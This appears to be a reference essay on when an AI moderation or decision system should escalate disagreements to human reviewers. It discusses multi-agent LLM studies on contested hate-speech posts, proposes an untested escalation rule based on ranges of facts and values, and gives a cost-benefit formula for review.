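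Two residents can accept the same range, with the same odds for each number in it, and still disagree about which mistake would be worse. This is a value disagreement, like Ruth and Omar's over the solvent, so it belongs in the value remainder. Escalating it is therefore consistent with the fourth policy, but the system must give people the range. Human reviewers have more right than the system to choose which error to risk, though they can't make weak evidence stronger.

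They may also find a way to avoid the choice. For example, the council could install cameras at half of the dangerous junctions, chosen at random, keep the records for only a day, and vote again after two years. That would be less intrusive than a permanent system and produce better evidence than more discussion.

### Five agents and 600 posts

In their 2026 workshop paper *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, Wawer and Chudziak tested one way to detect which cases need a human decision. They used posts from the Measuring Hate Speech collection, which preserves the separate ratings that several people gave each post. They chose 200 posts whose ratings differed little, 200 whose ratings differed moderately, and 200 whose ratings differed a lot.

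Five AI agents then judged whether to keep or remove each post. All five ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3, but each had instructions to focus on a different concern: preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression or legal standards. Each wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A program turned each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the five lists were.

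Wawer and Chudziak expected people to disagree most about posts on which agents reasoned similarly but reached different verdicts. Agents that describe a post the same way and still disagree about removing it might be weighing the same considerations differently, which would suggest a conflict of values. If their reasoning also differs, they may have understood the post differently.

| Agents' reasoning | Agents' verdicts | Posts | Average disagreement among people |
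|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 85 | 0.813 |
| Different | Different | 361 | 0.763 |
| Similar | Same | 23 | 0.667 |
| Different | Same | 131 | 0.356 |

When the agents' verdicts differed, people tended to disagree as well. But the gap between 0.813 and 0.763 was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that, when agents disagree, similar reasoning identifies the more contested posts. Wawer and Chudziak sent both groups to people, a total of 446 posts, or 74 percent of the sample. They were therefore not using the method to separate value disagreements from other kinds, and it would have saved human moderators only about a quarter of their work.

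Even a clear gap would not have shown that people disagreed about values. In the two rows where the agents reached the same verdict, people disagreed much more when the agents' reasoning was similar. The smaller group has only 23 posts, but the pattern suggests that similar reasoning may reflect something about the posts, such as a familiar controversial topic, rather than a value conflict specifically.

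The similarity measure could also misclassify disagreements. Two agents could disagree about a fact in almost the same words, for example if one writes that "these people" refers to an ethnic group and the other writes that it doesn't. Two agents with different values may discuss different things, such as the victim's feelings and the speaker's rights, which would make their value disagreement look like a difference in understanding.

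Wawer and Chudziak's *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes more selective rules. The system would send a post to people when its agents reasoned similarly but reached different verdicts. If their reasoning also differed, the system would first look for more context or have the agents deliberate again. If the agents agreed on a verdict, the system would decide automatically and record any differences in their reasons. A high risk of harm or a legal requirement would send any post to people. If the risk was low and review was costly, the system could decide a post that it would otherwise escalate.

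Looking for context is sensible when a post is unclear, but the evidence for treating the two groups differently is weak. When Wawer and Chudziak used the same set-up on another 600 posts, human disagreement averaged 0.782 on the 76 posts that these rules would send to people and 0.751 on the 382 for which the system would seek context. If the system found no further context, people would have nearly as much reason to review the second group as the first. In the same test, about 40 percent of the posts the method flagged were among the most contested third, compared with the 33 percent expected from random flagging.

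A larger study, *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), tested 1,000 posts with a different model and got somewhat better results. Human disagreement averaged 0.81 on the 127 posts where the agents reasoned similarly but reached different verdicts, and 0.73 on the 635 where both reasoning and verdicts differed. The method scored 0.59 at finding the most contested quarter of posts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed posts and false alarms. A simpler method that looked only at how different the agents' reasoning was scored 0.51. The advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions, so it came from giving them different perspectives.

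In this study, Wawer and Chudziak no longer treat the pattern as proof of a value conflict. They discuss a post complaining that "these people" are out of touch with reality and are ruining what the writer's own side has built. The agents identified much the same features in the post, but those focused on harm and community norms favored removing it, while those focused on free expression and the law favored keeping it. Nobody knows who "these people" are, and knowing might have settled the disagreement, even though it looks like a clash between protecting a group and protecting political speech. Wawer and Chudziak conclude that their method can't determine why people disagree. It may still be useful for choosing which posts people should review, but a system that escalates only value disagreements would need to identify the reason for each disagreement.

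### A rule for escalation

The rule in this section is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it. It avoids some of the problems with labels by starting from the decision. The system works out what the decision would be under every credible combination of facts and weights, then identifies what makes it change.

The credible range of facts should include every estimate that a well-informed person on either side could defend, not just the model's best guess. The credible range of weights should come from the people the decision affects, through surveys or conditional questions. The model should not exclude a weight based on its own assessment of what is reasonable.

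The table applies the rule to four versions of the camera dispute. In each, two studies disagree about how many lives the cameras save, and two groups of residents disagree about how many lives the loss of privacy is worth. A group wants the cameras if they save more lives than the group thinks the loss of privacy is worth.

| Lives saved a year | Privacy cost, in lives | What changes the verdict? | What the system should do |
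|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 12 | 3 or 6 | Neither facts nor weights | Decide, and publish the reasons |
| 2 or 12 | 4 or 6 | Facts | Investigate further, and have people review the decisive fact |
| 8 or 12 | 3 or 20 | Weights | Escalate the value question now |
| 2 or 12 | 4 or 20 | Both | Ask conditional questions while investigating the facts |

In the first version, the score is 8 − 6 = +2 even when we use the most pessimistic study and the values of the residents who care most about privacy, so everyone wants the cameras. The system can recommend them without a vote. It should still publish the ranges it used, because a resident may be able to show that one was too narrow.

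In the second case, nobody wants the cameras if they save 2 lives and everybody does if they save 12. The result depends on the choice between the two studies, so people should check that choice. A vote on privacy would be pointless. If the deadline arrives before the check is done, the council has to decide which risk to take, and that decision should go to people.

More research would not help in the third version. Residents who consider the loss of privacy as bad as losing 3 lives want the cameras whichever study is right. Those who consider it as bad as losing 20 oppose them either way, as does anyone who thinks the state must not track innocent people however many lives it saves. The system should send the question to people at once rather than commission another study.

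In the fourth version, no one wants the cameras if they save 2 lives, but the town is divided if they save 12. Residents can vote on the second case while researchers try to find out which study is right. If it turns out that the cameras would save 2 lives, the vote will have been unnecessary, but waiting for the research to vote could have delayed the decision by months.

Real ranges are continuous, and a few residents will nearly always be close to the point where their verdict changes. The system should therefore check whether the collective decision would change, and report how many people would be on the losing side. It should also follow the exceptions that Wawer and Chudziak suggest for high risks and legal requirements. If the two sides trust no common source, there is no credible range of facts that both accept, so the whole decision should go to people.

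### What a review is worth

Even a question that fits the rule may not be worth anyone's time. A review is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

(chance of a wrong decision without review − chance with review) × cost of a wrong decision > cost of review

For a question of values, a wrong decision is one that the people affected would reject if they had considered it properly.

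Suppose an AI system moderates posts for a local forum, and a human review costs $2. On posts like the one about "these people", the system is wrong 20 percent of the time, and a reviewer would reduce that to 5 percent. If a wrong decision does $10 of harm, a review prevents 0.15 × $10 = $1.50 of harm on average, which is less than the review costs. The system should decide such posts itself and let users appeal. If the post names someone's home address and a wrong decision would do $1,000 of harm, a review prevents $150 of harm on average, far more than the $2 cost.

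One drawback of a review is the delay. If speed cameras would save ten lives a year, waiting three months for a citizens' panel to approve them would mean two or three more deaths. The council might accept that delay for a permanent system that records every journey, but not for a trial that it can cancel.

How much a wrong decision matters is partly a value judgment. A system that gave little weight to a loss of privacy would send hardly any privacy questions for review, and residents would never get the chance to correct it. People should therefore set such weights before the system uses them, and reviewers should check a random sample of the cases it did not send them.
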